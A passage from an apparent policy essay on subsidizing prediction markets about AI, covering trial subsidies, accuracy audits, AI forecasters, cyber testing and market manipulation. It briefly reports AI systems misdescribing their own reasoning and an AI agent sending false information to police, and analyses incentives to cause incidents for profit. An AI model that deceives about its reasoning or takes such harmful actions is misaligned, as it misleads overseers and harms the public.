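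Small markets can still fail. DARPA funded a later set of social science experiments, and the organizers of a market on their results hoped for at least 50 traders. Only 39 people traded, and neither the market nor the accompanying survey predicted the results well.

DARPA then tried the idea at scale in its SCORE programme, which set out to rate the credibility of published claims in the social sciences. One team, Replication Markets, asked forecasters about some 3,000 of these claims. Testing a claim costs far more than forecasting it, so other researchers could repeat only a small fraction of the studies. Because traders did not know which ones, they had to spread their effort over thousands of claims, most of which would never be tested. SCORE also partly funded *Design and Analysis of a Synthetic Prediction Market using Dynamic Convex Sets* (2021), which describes a market where the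 traders are computer programs instead of people.

The nearest AI equivalent would be a market on the results of a scheduled test. A safety institute could announce that in March it will run a stated set of hacking tasks on the five leading models, give fifty outside specialists a small stake each, and let them trade for two weeks beforehand. The market would forecast only a few months ahead, but before anyone paid for a five-year contract, it would show whether specialists can predict such results at all.

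### A $6,875 trial on Polymarket

The only completed trial of a donor subsidy on a large real-money exchange was tiny. Ezra Brodey, a former head of markets at a smaller exchange, raised $8,000 for it in 2023 through a grants programme of the blog Astral Codex Ten. Brodey's *Subsidize Real Money Prediction Markets on High Impact Topics* describes the plan to run an automated market maker on Polymarket as "dumb money" for informed traders to win. Polymarket was then closed to Americans, so the programmer Nuño Sempere, a Spanish citizen, placed the money.

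Brodey spent $6,875, of which $800 paid for programming, and also put in about 40 unpaid hours. The program put $6,040 into six markets.

| Question | Money put in | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Will Ukraine cut the land route between Russia and Crimea by November? | $2,960 | −$2,942 |
| Is the room-temperature superconductor real? | $1,210 | −$938 |
| Will North Korea test a nuclear weapon? | $805 | −$454 |
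| Will there be a military intervention in Niger? | $455 | −$28 |
| Will Russia and Ukraine declare a ceasefire this year? | $305 | −$41 |
| Does GPT-4 have at least 500 billion parameters? | $305 | +$11 |

The total loss was $4,391 when Brodey added it up, with some of the money still in the markets. He credited the program with $76,292 of trading and reported $17.37 of volume for every dollar of liquidity, which is the trading divided by the loss. Dividing by the money put in gives $12.63. Neither figure measures the quality of the forecasts. The trial was partly meant to compare the accuracy of real-money and play-money markets, but Brodey did not get as far as measuring it.

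Only one of the six questions was about AI. It received 5% of the money and was about an undisclosed fact concerning a model that OpenAI had already released. Brodey had also wanted a market on AI regulation. Polymarket's managers were enthusiastic at first but later preferred questions that would settle soon and might go viral. They turned down some questions they had earlier agreed to, and they created contracts for two others, on Libyan elections and an Iranian nuclear deal, but did not publish them. The superconductor market would probably have existed without the subsidy. A few thousand dollars gave a donor little say over what a commercial exchange listed, and Brodey thought a larger subsidy would have given more.

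Brodey also came to doubt the method. Two-thirds of the loss came from the Crimea market. He concluded that a program that always offers to trade is worth paying for during fast-moving news. For a slow question, he thought it better to hire a full-time trader who would occasionally make large offers and withdraw during periods of excitement. Before the trial, a critic had argued that the first trader would take most of the money. Brodey had replied that paying interest on people's holdings would probably be best, if it weren't so hard to arrange.

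Brodey rated the project 8 out of 10, but others may have thought less of it. Projects on Manifund can sell an "impact certificate", which is a share in the credit for what they achieved. The blogger Scott Alexander offered to buy most of this project's certificate at a price that valued the whole project at $600.

In a second request on Manifund, for a larger version, Brodey asked for $90,000, made up of $57,000 for subsidies, $25,000 for six months of his own salary and $8,000 for Sempere's work. He described the salary as below the market rate. More than a third of the budget would have paid people to write questions, do research and deal with the exchange.

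### What the largest donor funds now

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has been the most important charitable funder of forecasting. Its latest open call for forecasting proposals closed in February 2026. It offered grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years in two areas. The first was AI models that make forecasts or help with parts of the work, such as explaining the reasons behind a forecast. The second was research and tools to make AI systems reason soundly, including fact-checkers and tests of whether models are truthful and consistent.

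Neither area includes subsidies for traders. The smallest grant would have paid for Brodey's trial fourteen times over, so the foundation could afford to repeat the trial with better measurement, but it chose to spend the money on improving the forecaster.

### Who was waiting for the answers?

Hardly any of these programmes began with someone who needed a particular forecast. IARPA wanted hundreds of events that would settle within months so that it could compare the five teams in ACE, and it didn't need an official's decision to depend on each answer. Hanson hoped that SciCast's users would submit thousands of questions, but SciCast ended with about 800, which came from government agencies, popular suggestions and software that searched scientific papers and patents for trends. Brodey's questions had to suit Polymarket. The replication markets are the clear exception, because other researchers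 had already decided that those findings were worth paying to test.

Long lists of questions also mean fewer forecasts for each question. ACE collected about 2,000 forecasts per question across its five teams. At 200 forecasts a day, SciCast would have collected about 130 per question between its launch and its closure. A sponsor with money for a few hundred active forecasters would do better with thirty AI questions than with eight hundred, particularly if it first asked a regulator or an insurer which questions to include.

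Losing a sponsor is harder to guard against. Research agencies fund projects for fixed terms, so a market can lose its grant without having failed. SciCast had 10,000 users, the support of two large scientific societies and a favorable evaluation, but still could not find anyone to take it over in time. DAGGRE and SciCast together lasted about four years, which is shorter than the five-year contracts on employment that the essay in Justified Posteriors proposes.

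When SciCast shut down, its users lost only points. If a real-money exchange closed a market early, it would have to refund everyone or settle at the latest price, and either way a trader who had done years of research would lose most of the reward. A sponsor can prevent this by depositing the whole subsidy before trading starts. This is possible with a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) because the largest possible loss is known in advance. The sponsor would also have to set aside money for settlement, including fees for judges and auditors who may not be needed until 2031.

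## How accurate are the prices, and would the money buy more elsewhere?

Before setting aside money until 2031, a sponsor would want evidence that prediction market prices are accurate. The audit in Asterisk is a good place to start. Its writer founded FutureSearch, which competes with the markets by selling AI forecasts, but also set up Google's current internal prediction market and was once Metaculus's chief technology officer.

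### An audit of 6,797 markets

The writer started with about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, nearly all from January 2024 to early March 2026. Removing sport, cryptocurrency prices, entertainment, weather and similar categories left 13,500. FutureSearch's software then sorted these by how somebody might use the forecast, such as to monitor a risk or plan around a new tariff, and 6,797 looked potentially useful. Another auditor would have chosen differently. For example, the writer left out all of Kalshi's climate markets but kept 184 markets on whether leaders' claims were credible, and two-thirds of the money in those markets went on speculation about the Jeffrey Epstein files.

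To measure accuracy, the writer calculated Brier scores and calibration from prices 90, 30 and 7 days before settlement, using the midpoint between the offers to buy and sell. Among markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter markets, the writer found no statistically significant link between trading and accuracy. Perhaps the busiest short markets are about entertaining subjects, and experts take time to arrive. Or perhaps much of the volume comes from a few people betting thousands of dollars each, rather than from a crowd.

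This seems to favor a subsidy, since most useful AI contracts would last longer than 90 days. But traders chose which markets to trade in, and they may have preferred subjects that newspapers and analysts had already covered extensively. If so, the trading did not cause the accuracy, and paying for more trading would not help. A sponsor could test this by writing pairs of similar questions, subsidizing one of each pair at random and comparing Brier scores. If the subsidy improved the score by 0.02 on average, and the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.15, the sponsor would need about 440 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

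Kalshi's pandemic contracts suggest that a market may not spot AI incidents early. Its weekly questions about COVID-19 cases and vaccinations drew about $8,000 each. A contract on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and cases did exceed that number. That miss alone could be chance, but one writer found several big misses in these thin markets. Newspapers now often quote prices on a crisis that is already under way, but the writer had not seen a story prompted by a price, because a subject must be in the news before enough people trade on it. A sponsor's market maker could operate without many traders, but at least one informed person would still need to notice the market.

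The writer was also unimpressed by the $25 million of trading on AI questions. The questions cover short periods and rely on Arena's votes, and the answers would hardly help a firm choose a supplier or a policymaker choose a regulation. People inside the companies probably know far more than anyone else about short-term questions, so an accurate price may reflect leaked information rather than a new forecast. These criticisms concern the contracts that the exchanges chose to list, and the writer thinks better ones could emerge because people do want to know about AI.

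### Contracts on official statistics

*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a working paper by a Federal Reserve economist and two academics, is more favorable to prediction markets. It compares Kalshi's prices with the forecasts that central bankers already use. Kalshi's average error in forecasting the Federal Reserve's interest rate 150 days ahead was very similar to that of the professionals in the New York Fed's survey. The outcome Kalshi rated most likely on the day before each rate decision since 2022 was always correct, a significant improvement on the futures market. Kalshi also beat the Bloomberg consensus of economists on headline inflation, and roughly matched it on unemployment and on inflation without food and energy.

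The New York Fed's survey comes out about every six weeks, while Kalshi's prices change during the day. In the summer of 2025, the chance of a July rate cut implied by Kalshi's prices rose to 25% after two Fed governors spoke, then fell after strong employment figures. Kalshi also lists contracts at several thresholds, and their prices together show how likely traders think each range of outcomes is. If "inflation above 2.5%" costs 70 cents and "inflation above 2.6%" costs 45, traders put the chance of a figure between the two at about 25%. A sponsor could use the same kind of contracts for benchmark scores.

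These contracts had three advantages. A trusted agency publishes the number on a known date, professional firms make the market, and traders can read dozens of other forecasts. Even so, a questionnaire did about as well as the market at 150 days. AI incident contracts would have none of these advantages. Contracts on employment in particular occupations would share the first, which supports the plan in Justified Posteriors, but they would run for one to five years instead of five months.

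### Markets against polls

IARPA's ACE contest produced a more direct comparison, reported in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017). The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a market with an order book or to state probabilities in a poll, alone or in teams. Participants forecast 261 events over two seasons. Traders competed on earnings, and poll participants competed on Brier scores.

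The market beat a simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. Recalibrating usually means moving an average away from 50%, because a simple average loses some of what the group knows. Suppose two people start at 50%, each see separate evidence, and both move to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen all the evidence would say about 84%, because the odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 49 to 9.

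The polls outperformed the market most at the start of long-running questions, which is when a sponsor would most want a forecast about AI in 2031. A heavily subsidized market might have done better than this one. Still, the result makes it hard to justify paying much more for a market than for a well-run tournament.

A sponsor can also ask traders for their own probability estimates, which costs almost nothing, and combine them with market prices. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that this combination was significantly more accurate than prices alone.

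Metaculus's tournament on AI and jobs offered $35,000 in prizes. The same money would cover the worst-case losses of ten LMSR markets that open at 50%, each with *b* at about $5,000. A trader who correctly moved one of those prices to 60% would gain about $100 on average. The markets' sponsor keeps any money that traders don't win, while the tournament pays out its prizes even if the forecasts are poor. But people can enter a tournament without tying up money for years. The main danger with prizes is that if only the top few forecasters win, those in the middle have the best chance of winning if they submit extreme forecasts. Paying in proportion to accuracy avoids this.

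### Asking a panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The fifth round, published in February 2026, included a question on when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, and superforecasters were the most optimistic group. Five months later, the institute announced that AI had probably matched their score. Even the most optimistic group's forecast now looks cautious, although the institute did not announce that AI had beaten the score.

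The problem goes beyond this panel. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. Repeated misses in the same direction suggest a consistent mistake, though one miss alone would prove little. Traders could profit by correcting the mistake, but they read the same experts and so may make it too. Alexander also notes that some specialists dispute whether there is a problem at all.

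Expert panels can also estimate the chance of a catastrophe if a warning sign appears, which markets on warning signs leave out. Nobody could score the experts on that estimate, so a sponsor should prefer experts who have forecast accurately on questions that did settle.

### Have AI forecasters caught up?

When GPT-4.5 was the best model on ForecastBench, its Brier score was 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute's later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the central estimate at November 2026.

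In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer reliably distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. But the human forecasts dated from 2024 and were about different questions, so the institute had to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, though discussion and updating are what make superforecasters good. Good Judgment has a stake because it sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

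Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and AI programs, or bots, answer the same new questions. In its spring 2026 tournament, it also hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots could not copy them. The table shows how the bots scored against a team of ten professionals, with zero meaning a tie.

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
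| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he doubted a year earlier that language models could compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, though he has since started working with an AI forecasting company.

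AI forecasters have matched the best human forecasters on questions that settle within a few months, at roughly the projected time. Parity has not been shown for five-year questions, and the record on AI progress suggests that AI forecasters who matched the best humans on that subject would also make the same mistakes. Alexander adds that AI forecasters are probably still worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how a new law would change the number of accidents.

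### What AI forecasters borrow from markets

*The Copier Line* tests whether forecasters improve on the market and crowd forecasts that ForecastBench shows them for half of its questions. Of 527 forecasters, mostly AI systems, 442 did significantly worse than if they had repeated the forecast they saw. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so.

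The institute also gives its own basic models the same questions with and without that number. Without it, they scored 51.5 on an index where answering 50% every time scores 50. With it, they scored 68.1, but copying the number would have scored about 71. These models lack the search tools of the best systems, so the comparison exaggerates how much the best systems depend on the number. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of the test.

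Given the parity results, a sponsor could easily make the mistake of replacing a market with an AI forecaster that works well partly because the market exists. On an obscure question about hospital software, the AI would have no market price to start from. Metaculus's results are reassuring because the bots did well without seeing the professionals' answers, but the questions covered subjects such as Tesla's quarterly deliveries, where public information is plentiful.

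ForecastBench is also a limited guide to AI questions because half of its market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little to forecast. When the price is nearer 50%, the average forecaster comes closer to matching its accuracy.

### What a test can tell an official

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has strong security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke through, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run they completed, without human help. A model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time only that April.

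An official can learn from this which models have the ability, what routes they found, and that a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The official can also judge how far to trust the result, knowing that AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which AISI had consulted on the design, told organizations to reassess their resilience. If a contract on whether any model would solve Zero Energy this year had climbed from 20 cents to 60, officials would have had a reason to worry, but they would not have learned from the price what to repair.

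A test shows what today's models can do, but it can't show when criminals will use them or when a freely downloadable model will catch up. Results can surprise even the testers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, reports that experts spent five months building the test, Zero Energy, and expected it to hold for some time. A good forecast in the spring might have persuaded them to make it harder.

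Testing is also expensive to start. If five specialists, each paid $150,000 a year, built the network, their time cost about $310,000, almost nine times the prize pool of the Metaculus tournament on jobs. However, AISI can reuse the network to track weaker models.

### Cost, speed and reasons

| Method | Cost | Speed | Reasons given | Private knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidized market | From hundreds of dollars for a rough forecast to millions for a rare disaster | Minutes after news, if someone is watching | None, except in traders' comments | From anyone who can trade and finds it worthwhile |
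| Tournament | Tens of thousands of dollars for a set of questions | Days, then whenever people return | Often | From those who enter, though prizes may not reward a single secret |
| Hired superforecasters | Thousands of dollars | Weeks | Yes | Little |
| Expert panel | Staff time and any fees | Weeks per round | Yes, if the organizer asks | Some, if experts are free to share it |
| AI forecasters | A small computing or subscription cost | Minutes | Yes | None, unless somebody supplies it |
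| Direct testing | Months of work, then a small cost per run | Hours per run | A record of what the model did | Yes, if the developer gives access |

When a forecast comes with reasons, an official can evaluate it. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents the reasoning of three companies' AI systems alongside expert and community forecasts. Such explanations can reveal a weakness. Good Judgment notes that when the Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on Federal Reserve decisions, the AI matched the market, but it explained that for one forecast it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". An official who read that would know not to count the AI and the market as two independent opinions. However, AI systems don't always describe their reasoning truthfully, so a persuasive explanation isn't evidence of accuracy.

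A market is still better at keeping up with events without anyone commissioning a new forecast. ForecastBench shows participants forecasts that are ten days old. Those forecasts had a Brier score of 0.084, while current prices on the same questions scored 0.077. Ten days of news and trading improved the forecasts by nearly half as much as a year's progress in AI models. An AI forecaster can also update daily, but it would probably use those same prices as input.

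A market also keeps the advantage of offering anyone a reward for facts that the sponsor doesn't know exist. A nurse who has watched a hospital's AI system fail all month may not be on any list of experts, and an AI forecaster relies mostly on published information.

### Would cheap AI traders reduce the subsidy?

A sponsor has to offer traders enough profit to cover the cost of their research. Suppose a price stands at 50% and the public evidence, properly read, points to 60%. If a human team would spend $3,000 working that out, the sponsor has to set the LMSR's *b* at about $149,000 to cover their cost, and could lose up to $103,000. If an AI can do the same work for $10, *b* can be about $500 and the sponsor can lose at most about $340.

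Those figures depend on AI traders knowing when they are right. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six leading models each traded with $10,000 of real money for 57 days from January 2026. They lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, but only about 1% on average on Polymarket, where they traded for a shorter time and could choose among all the markets. Doing more research did not improve their returns. Much better models have come out since, and an LMSR is easier to beat than a professional market maker. But a sponsor can't yet assume that a few dollars will attract competent AI traders.

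More bots would not necessarily make prices more accurate. In Metaculus's summer tournament, a team of the ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A market would gradually take money away from the bad bots, but with five-year contracts that could take years.

If AI traders do become reliable, they will make it cheaper to get public information into the price. But the sponsor could then get the same information for less by running the AI itself, without a market. The sponsor would still have to pay as much as before for the nurse's knowledge. If the price stood at 60% and she had good reason to think the chance was 95%, correcting it would earn her about $170 on average with *b* at $500, and about $3,300 with *b* at $10,000. Only the larger sum seems likely to attract someone who has never traded.

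A sponsor that chose the larger subsidy should avoid paying traders for information that is already public. With *b* at $10,000, an AI trader would earn about $200 for $10 of work by moving the price from 50% to 60%. The sponsor can instead ask several AI forecasters for estimates and open the market at the median, so that traders profit only by improving on it.

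## Could someone distort the price or cause the event?

A sponsor that pays traders to improve a price also creates opportunities for dishonest traders. Suppose a subsidized market asks whether an AI agent will shut down a hospital service this year. A developer that fears regulation could buy "no" to make officials think the risk is low, even though it would expect to lose money on the trade. A trader who had bet on "yes" could try to collect the payout by bribing a judge to settle the contract wrongly or by sending an AI agent to attack a hospital.

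### Why a manipulator might improve the price

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, modelled a market in which one trader cares about the price as well as profit. If that trader is a developer known to want a low price, the others read less into a wave of selling. In the model, the target price they expect has no effect on the market. The part of the push they didn't expect does move the price, but it also means that the manipulator will lose money to better-informed traders, so more people find it worthwhile to do research. Greater uncertainty about the manipulator's aim can therefore make prices more accurate on average.

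Hanson defended this conclusion in the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* after a critic predicted that coal and oil companies would distort a market on climate change. He accepts that a single trade can move the price the wrong way, and claims only that prices are more accurate on average when traders know that somebody may be manipulating them. He admits that the theory is not an absolute guarantee.

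The theory assumes that whoever sets prices will discount suspicious orders. But an LMSR sets prices with a formula that responds to an order in the same way whoever places it, so other traders have to do all the correcting.

### Laboratory tests

Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter tested the idea in a 2006 experiment, which *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) summarizes. Participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount it would not pay and half knew the other, so together they could work out the answer. Some traders also received a bonus that grew with the median price. They tried to push prices up, but the other traders allowed for this and the attempt failed. It helped that everyone knew the manipulators wanted a higher price.

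In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who could not trade and had to guess the asset's value from the market. Manipulators earned more if observers guessed a particular value, whether or not it was right. The manipulators tried to influence the price, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate.

Deck and colleagues then gave manipulators much more power. Eight ordinary traders each received a hint about whether an asset would pay 100 or nothing, and each hint had a two-thirds chance of being correct. The manipulator knew the answer and had a third of the money in the market. The manipulator's pay depended only on how badly the market's observers guessed, so trading losses didn't matter. The correlation between average prices and the best estimate from all eight hints was 0.69 in the session without manipulators and 0.02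 in the session with them, so the manipulated prices were useless.

The researchers ran only one session of each kind and deliberately favored the manipulators. But a large AI developer has much in common with those manipulators. It may know the answer, it has more money than everyone else in an obscure market, and it could treat its losses as a lobbying expense. The main difference is that new traders can join a real exchange when the price is wrong, while the experiment was limited to eight.

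### Attacks on election markets

On 15 October 2004, a single trader on the exchange TradeSports sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that their price fell from 54 to 10 within minutes. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, found that the price was statistically back to normal three minutes after the selling stopped. After a smaller attack that September, the price took about 45 minutes to recover.

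The October attack may have succeeded anyway, because it cost about $20,000 and was covered in The Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. A manipulator who wants a headline needs the price to stay wrong only until a reporter sees it. That may be easier now that Kalshi has announced partnerships with CNBC, CNN and Fox (*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, 2026). Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana interviewed 27 people about Polymarket and argue in *Prediction Laundering* (2026) that its display makes a few rich traders' bets look like the opinion of a crowd.

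One of the two economists who did the TradeSports analysis tried to manipulate a market himself. In 2000 he made 11 planned trades on the presidential election in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, and used a digit of the Dow Jones index to choose which party to back. He spent $3,116, about 2% of all trading in those markets, and traded in the evening, when few people were watching. Half of the effect on prices disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve.

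Rhode and Strumpf also searched newspapers from 1880 to 1944, when New York's party officials openly bet on elections. They found 46 accusations of manipulation, fake bets or bluffing. Prices generally returned close to their earlier level within days, but when the data included state and city races, alleged Democratic manipulation still had some effect after five days. Accusations are weak evidence, but fewer people would have noticed a wrong price on a governor's race than on a presidential one, and fewer still would notice one in a market on hospital software.

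### How long distortions last on Manifold

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment for AI markets. The experiment used 817 markets on Manifold, many of them about AI, with an average of 27 traders each. Rasooly and Rozzi bet enough to raise the price by 5 percentage points in a randomly chosen third of the markets, bet enough to lower it by 5 points in another third, and placed no bets in the rest. No bet cost more than the equivalent of $2.

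| Time after the bets | Gap between raised and lowered prices | Share of the effect undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | None |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

More than half of the distortion remained after two months. In markets with above-median trading in the day before the bet, 51% of the effect disappeared within a week, compared with 19% in other markets. For questions that also appeared on Metaculus, 47% disappeared within a week, compared with 23% for the rest, though this difference was only weakly significant. Busier markets and those on Metaculus may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

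Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that traders partly believed the false price. In their simulations, all of the distortion remains if traders fully believe the market price. A Metaculus forecast gives traders a second estimate besides the price.

A smaller follow-up used 110 markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. The researchers moved each price by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. The distortions were again still present when measurements ended after a week, though they may have faded faster. Neither experiment shows what would happen in a market with hundreds of thousands of dollars at stake. Rasooly and Rozzi expect that a price change of the same size could last longer in such a market, because it would cost more to undo and look more like informed trading.

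### The price of a false forecast

Suppose a sponsor's LMSR market has *b* set to $10,000, and "yes" is correctly priced at 30 cents. The table shows how much a developer would pay to make the event look less likely.

| Price pushed down to | Cash needed | Profit if the event does not happen | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | $1,823 | $690 | $64 |
| 20 cents | $4,055 | $1,335 | $282 |
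| 10 cents | $10,986 | $2,513 | $1,537 |
| 5 cents | $17,918 | $3,054 | $3,238 |

The developer can make a 30% risk look like a 10% risk at an average cost of $1,537. There is a 70% chance that the event won't happen and the developer will profit from the trade. If a proposed regulation would cost the developer $5 million, the trade is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that regulation by about 0.03 percentage points.

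A trader who moves the price back to 30 cents will gain the same $1,537 on average, from the developer, not the sponsor. If someone did this every week, the developer would lose about $80,000 over a year by pushing the price back down each time. A large company could still afford that, but the price would be right much of the time.

Traders will correct a distorted price only if they notice the change and recognize it as a distortion. Suppose a trader sees the price fall from 30 cents to 10 and thinks it equally likely that a manipulator sold or that an insider had good news. She would then estimate the event's probability at 20%. Moving the price to 20 cents would earn her $444 on average, less than a third of what she would gain if she were sure a manipulator had sold, and half the distortion would remain. This resembles what happened on Manifold.

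The smallest distortions are the least likely to be corrected, because nobody will do much research to earn $64 by correcting a 5-point error. Such an error would rarely matter to an official who treats the price as a rough guide, but it could matter a great deal if a rule required a safety review whenever the price passed 28 cents.

A larger subsidy makes manipulation more expensive and correction more profitable. If *b* were $100,000, pushing the price from 30 cents to 10 would cost about $15,400 on average, and traders who pushed it back could earn as much. The sponsor's greatest possible loss on a market that opened at 50 cents would rise to about $69,000. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), which simulates traders with different budgets and habits, finds that a rich trader's influence also depends on how firmly the others hold their opinions and how readily they follow one another.

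### Tampering with the settlement source

The clearest statistical evidence of tampering comes from Polymarket's contracts on whether a financial asset's price will rise over a few minutes. A trader who holds "yes" can buy the asset just before the deadline, pushing its price up for long enough to win. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) shows that traders did this, at the expense of others in the prediction market, and that it made the asset's own price less informative. On 30 July 2026 Polymarket announced that it would settle these contracts on an average price over time, which sharply reduced the manipulation.

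Using an average reduces the effect of a brief push. If the contract uses the average price over 60 seconds, a two-second push has only a thirtieth of the effect it would have on a single closing price. Averaging would also help with the Arena contracts. A trader could recruit people to vote for a model shortly before Kalshi reads the ranking, but a two-week average would make this much harder.

Averaging can't protect a source that depends on one person's judgment. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, wrote that Polymarket bettors had pressed him to change a report on an Iranian missile, and that some had threatened to kill him. Their bets depended on whether the missile had struck Israel or air defenses had intercepted it.

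In November 2025, a map by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, briefly showed a Russian advance in the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad just before a Polymarket contract on the town was due to settle. The institute later said the edit was unauthorized. It did not publicly establish that the editor had bet on the contract.

Polymarket sends disputed settlements to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, and people who hold more UMA get more votes. In March 2025 one holder cast about a quarter of the votes on whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States. The contract settled as "yes" although the countries had not signed a deal, and Polymarket refused to refund the losers. Buying votes might be worthwhile for someone with a large enough bet. Rohanifar and colleagues found that users often argue about settlements on outside sites such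 as Discord, where a casual reader of the price won't see the arguments.

Traders could pressure the editors of an AI incident register, just as they could pressure those of a newspaper or a map. The register's editors may be volunteers or poorly paid staff, and a $100,000 contract could suddenly depend on whether they count a chatbot's mistake as the year's hundredth incident. Traders holding "yes" could send them dozens of doubtful reports, while those holding "no" could threaten to sue.

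Hiding an incident is an easier way to tamper with the outcome. The draft incident contract requires public confirmation by 31 December, so an employee who had bet on "no" and discovered a break-in in November could win by keeping it secret for a few weeks. Accepting confirmation from any of several organizations reduces this danger, but only if more than one of them knows about the break-in.

### Causing the event to win the bet

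Suppose an incident contract trades at 10 cents in a market where *b* is $10,000. Someone planning to cause the incident could spend $5,878 on "yes", raising the price to 50 cents, and profit by $16,094 when it happened. The bet makes the crime worthwhile if this profit exceeds the cost of causing the incident plus the expected penalty.

For a minor incident, the cost of causing it and the expected penalty can both be very low. A trader who bets that an AI agent will send false information to a police force, as Claude did in Philadelphia, could set up an agent with vague instructions and wait. The computing might cost a few dollars. If the trader has a 5% chance of being caught and would pay $50,000 to avoid the punishment, the expected penalty is $2,500. That leaves a profit of more than $13,000.

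By contrast, the contract gives a trader little reason to shut down a hospital. If the trader has a 50% chance of being caught and would pay $2 million to avoid years in prison, the expected penalty is $1 million. The technical cost of an attack is less of a deterrent than it used to be, as the cheap AI break-ins on the Zero Energy test network showed. But a criminal who could carry one out could make far more than $16,094 from a ransom demand, so the market adds little to the existing motive.

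A very large subsidy could add much more. In the earlier example of a catastrophe contract, with *b* at about $770,000, someone planning the catastrophe could spend about $530,000 on "yes", pushing the price from half a cent to 50 cents. If they then caused the catastrophe, they would collect a profit of about $3.5 million, paid by the sponsor.

The draft incident contract excludes break-ins that the agent's operator intended, so a trader who openly ordered an attack would not be paid. But judges would struggle to tell whether a careless operator had been careless on purpose. The contract also requires that a service stay closed for 24 hours. After a real break-in, a manager who held "yes" could reopen the service after 25 hours instead of 20 and claim to have been cautious.

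When a contract depends on a single firm's decisions, the outcome can be easy to influence without causing any damage. In October 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words that people had bet he or his colleagues would say. About $84,000 was at stake on Kalshi and Polymarket, though Armstrong treated it as a joke.

An AI company chooses when to release a model, what to charge for it and whether to publish its test results. The company wouldn't change a major release to win $16,000, but an employee who can move the date by two days might. The Justified Posteriors essay therefore warns against contracts that depend on one company's voluntary disclosures.

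### What protection would cost

The oldest protection is a limit on how much each person can bet. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* notes that earlier exchanges typically capped each trader at a few hundred to a few thousand dollars per market, and it recommends considering limits on order size. In the LMSR example, a $1,000 limit would let the developer push the price only from 30 cents to about 27. If several people had pushed it to 10 cents, one trader with the same limit could bring it back to nearly 19.

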